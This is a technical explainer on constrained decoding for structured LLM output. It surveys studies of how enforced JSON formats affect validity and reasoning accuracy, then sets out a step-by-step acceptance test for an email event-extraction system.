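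These engines have changed since January 2025, so the figures are better evidence of the kinds of error that occur than of how current products perform. More recent measurements also fall short of 100%. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes constrained decoding with XGrammar as guaranteeing valid structure, but in its own tests on a set of mathematics problems, 90.8% to 98.0% of XGrammar's outputs had the required structure, depending on the model. The paper doesn't explain the shortfall. One likely cause is that some outputs reached the token limit before closing their brackets.

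### Valid outputs with wrong answers

Reddy and colleagues give a simple example of an output that is valid but wrong. A model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply in JSON with a single field. The correct answer is x = 14, but with the format enforced, the model returned `{"answer": "27"}`, which is the value of 2x − 1.

A schema can also push a model into making things up. OpenAI warns that the model will try to fill in the schema even when the input is unrelated to it. If the schema requires a date as text and the message contains no date, the mask stops the model from omitting the field. Allowing the value null lets the model complete the output without inventing a date.

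Evaluations therefore need to test content as well as structure. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores both whether the values are right and whether they fit the schema. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that small models still make errors of meaning after enforcement removes their structural errors, and that the size of this gap depends on model size.

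### Whether format rules harm reasoning

Models give some wrong answers even without a format rule, so it is harder to tell whether the rule causes more of them. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that it does. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they compared ordinary text answers with answers in a JSON format described in the prompt. With JSON, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 49.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 75.1% to 48.9% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It hardly changed for Gemini 1.5 Flash (89.3% to 89.2%).

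Those drops came from instructions in the prompt, without a token mask. Some results also had a simpler explanation. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo did very badly in JSON mode, which forces valid JSON. It put the answer field before the reasoning field in every response, so it had to answer before it could reason.

Gemini, however, became more accurate at choosing a medical diagnosis from a list when JSON mode was on. With an enforced schema, GPT-4o mini, a newer model, scored about three points lower on GSM8K and about three points higher on the last-letter task, but both changes were within the variation between prompts.

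Geng and colleagues cite a reply by Will Kurt, who blamed the losses on poor prompts and badly designed schemas. They reran three of the reasoning tasks with Kurt's prompts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and a schema with fields for the reasoning and the answer. With each of four engines, accuracy was at least as high as without constraints. On GSM8K, it rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine.

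*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explains why room to reason matters. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of step-by-step work before each token. If the rule permits only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer in a single step. *CRANE* proves that no transformer could then always tell whether one node in a graph can be reached from another, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are the same. If the rule permits reasoning before the answer, then for any computation, some transformer can carry it out one step at a time. The negative result covers only rules with a finite set of possible answers, so it doesn't apply to a schema with an open-ended text field.

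The CRANE decoder lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker, enforces the grammar until the closing marker, and then lets it write freely again. It was tested with nine models on word problems whose answers are formulas. Enforcing the grammar from the start gave 13% to 42% correct answers. Each model scored within five percentage points of its result when answering directly with no grammar, so the grammar itself did little harm in this test. CRANE raised the range to 29% to 46% by adding reasoning. However, validity wasn't guaranteed, because the model has to produce the opening marker by itself, and between 88% and 100% of CRANE's formulas were valid.

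Reddy and colleagues found much larger losses from the mask itself. They used MATH500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems, and measured the effect of describing the format in the prompt separately from the effect of enforcing it. Their method, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, lets the model write an unrestricted draft, then has it generate the JSON under a mask with the draft in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

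| Model size (parameters) | Plain prompt | Format described | Format enforced | Draft, then enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 8 billion | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| 14 billion | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Describing the format lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, and enforcing it lowered them by a further 9 to 28. Lack of room to reason can't explain this, because the schema had a list of steps before the answer. Reddy and colleagues blame the distortion that masks cause. A model that would otherwise begin with "Ok" has to begin with a brace, and everything it writes afterwards follows an opening to which it assigned a very low probability. Having a draft already in the prompt makes the brace a much more likely next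 token.

Part of the draft's benefit comes from its extra length. When both methods used the same total number of tokens, the draft added 9.4 points for the smallest model, 3.4 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.6 for the 8-billion-parameter model. For the four models tested, converting the draft also turned between 16% and 27% of correct drafts into wrong final outputs.

Later studies don't agree on how large the effect is or where it comes from:

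- *The Format Tax* (2026) found that most open-weight models lose accuracy with structured output whether or not a mask enforces it, while recent closed models lose almost nothing.
- *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found no loss for Claude Sonnet, which stayed at about 89%, but a loss of 36 points for the weaker Claude Haiku. Adding the structure only after the reasoning recovered 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy in weaker models.
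- *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) found that enforcement helped some weak models, but that one model with 405 billion parameters fell from 92.5% to 35.0%.
- *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the cost of enforcement as 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. An early result for Qwen had looked far worse, but only because the token limit had cut off its reasoning.

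The most consistent finding is that letting a model reason before it has to follow the format recovers much of the loss. Anthropic's service works this way when thinking is switched on, because its grammar applies only to the final response. The loss varies so much between models that published averages can't predict it for a particular system.

### An acceptance test for one rule

Suppose a system extracts event details from emails. The rule is that every output must be valid JSON with exactly three fields, `event`, `date` and `city`, and have at most 120 tokens, including the end token. Each field holds text, or null if the email doesn't give that detail. The buyer can test the system as follows.

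1. Write the rule as a validator, separate from the decoder's own code. Try it on hand-written texts, including ones with a missing field, a fourth field, a repeated field, a number in place of text, or a comment after the closing brace. Then check that the decoder permits all the valid texts and blocks all the invalid ones.

2. Check what the developers have to prove. The shortest obvious output, `{"event":null,"date":null,"city":null}`, has 38 characters. Even at one token per character, it needs only 39 tokens with the end token, so a valid output fits the budget. The developers also have to show that every token the decoder permits leaves a completion that fits. The fields can't contain further objects, so a finite automaton can express the rule, and the exact budget check for automata applies.

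3. Send emails designed to produce long outputs. These might include an event name of 300 words, a name full of quotation marks (which JSON has to escape with extra characters), or an instruction to repeat the name fifty times. Every output should still be valid. Also try budgets that are too small for any valid output, to confirm that the decoder reports this instead of returning a fragment.

4. Test truncation separately if the system uses a hosted service, because OpenAI and Anthropic both say that an output cut off at the limit may not match the schema. Anthropic's advice is to retry with a higher limit, but here that would break the 120-token rule. The system needs another response, such as an error message sent outside the JSON channel.

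5. Send emails that the model is likely to refuse, and confirm that the system recognises each refusal. Replacing a refusal with three nulls would satisfy the validator, but it would wrongly tell the user that the email contained no details.

6. Run the validator on every output, both during the test and after the system goes into use. For each output, record the prompt, raw text, stop reason, token count and validator's result. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) keeps a similar record, because failures can come from the model, the prompt, the decoder, the schema or the validator. Report refusals, truncated outputs and invalid finished outputs separately.

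If 3,000 randomly chosen emails produce no invalid finished outputs, the decoder's true failure rate on such emails is probably below 0.1%. The emails from steps 3 to 5 don't belong in that calculation, because someone chose them to cause trouble, but a single invalid output from any of them disproves a claimed guarantee.

The long event names can also reveal a problem that the validator does not detect. Suppose the decoder writes `event` first and counts one token per character when estimating the remaining length. While the model is writing the event name, the shortest ending is `","date":null,"city":null}`, which takes 26 tokens plus the end token. The model can keep writing the name until 27 tokens remain, and then has to set the date and city to null even if the email states both. Putting `date` and `city` first in the schema would usually prevent this.

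The last step is to measure accuracy with and without the rule. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends doing this on the exact model that will be used. The buyer can run the same 1,000 emails, with answers checked by people, in four ways: free text, JSON requested in the prompt, JSON enforced, and a free draft followed by enforced JSON. All four need enough tokens to finish, or truncated outputs will distort the comparison.

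Suppose that, in a test on 1,000 emails, enforcement makes 30 answers wrong that were right when the prompt only requested JSON, and makes 20 wrong ones right. The net loss is 10 answers, or 1 percentage point. The standard error is about √50/1,000, or 0.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 2.4. If the buyer can accept a loss of up to 3 points, the system passes. If the limit is 1 point, the result is inconclusive, and the buyer would need about 4,000 emails to halve the interval.
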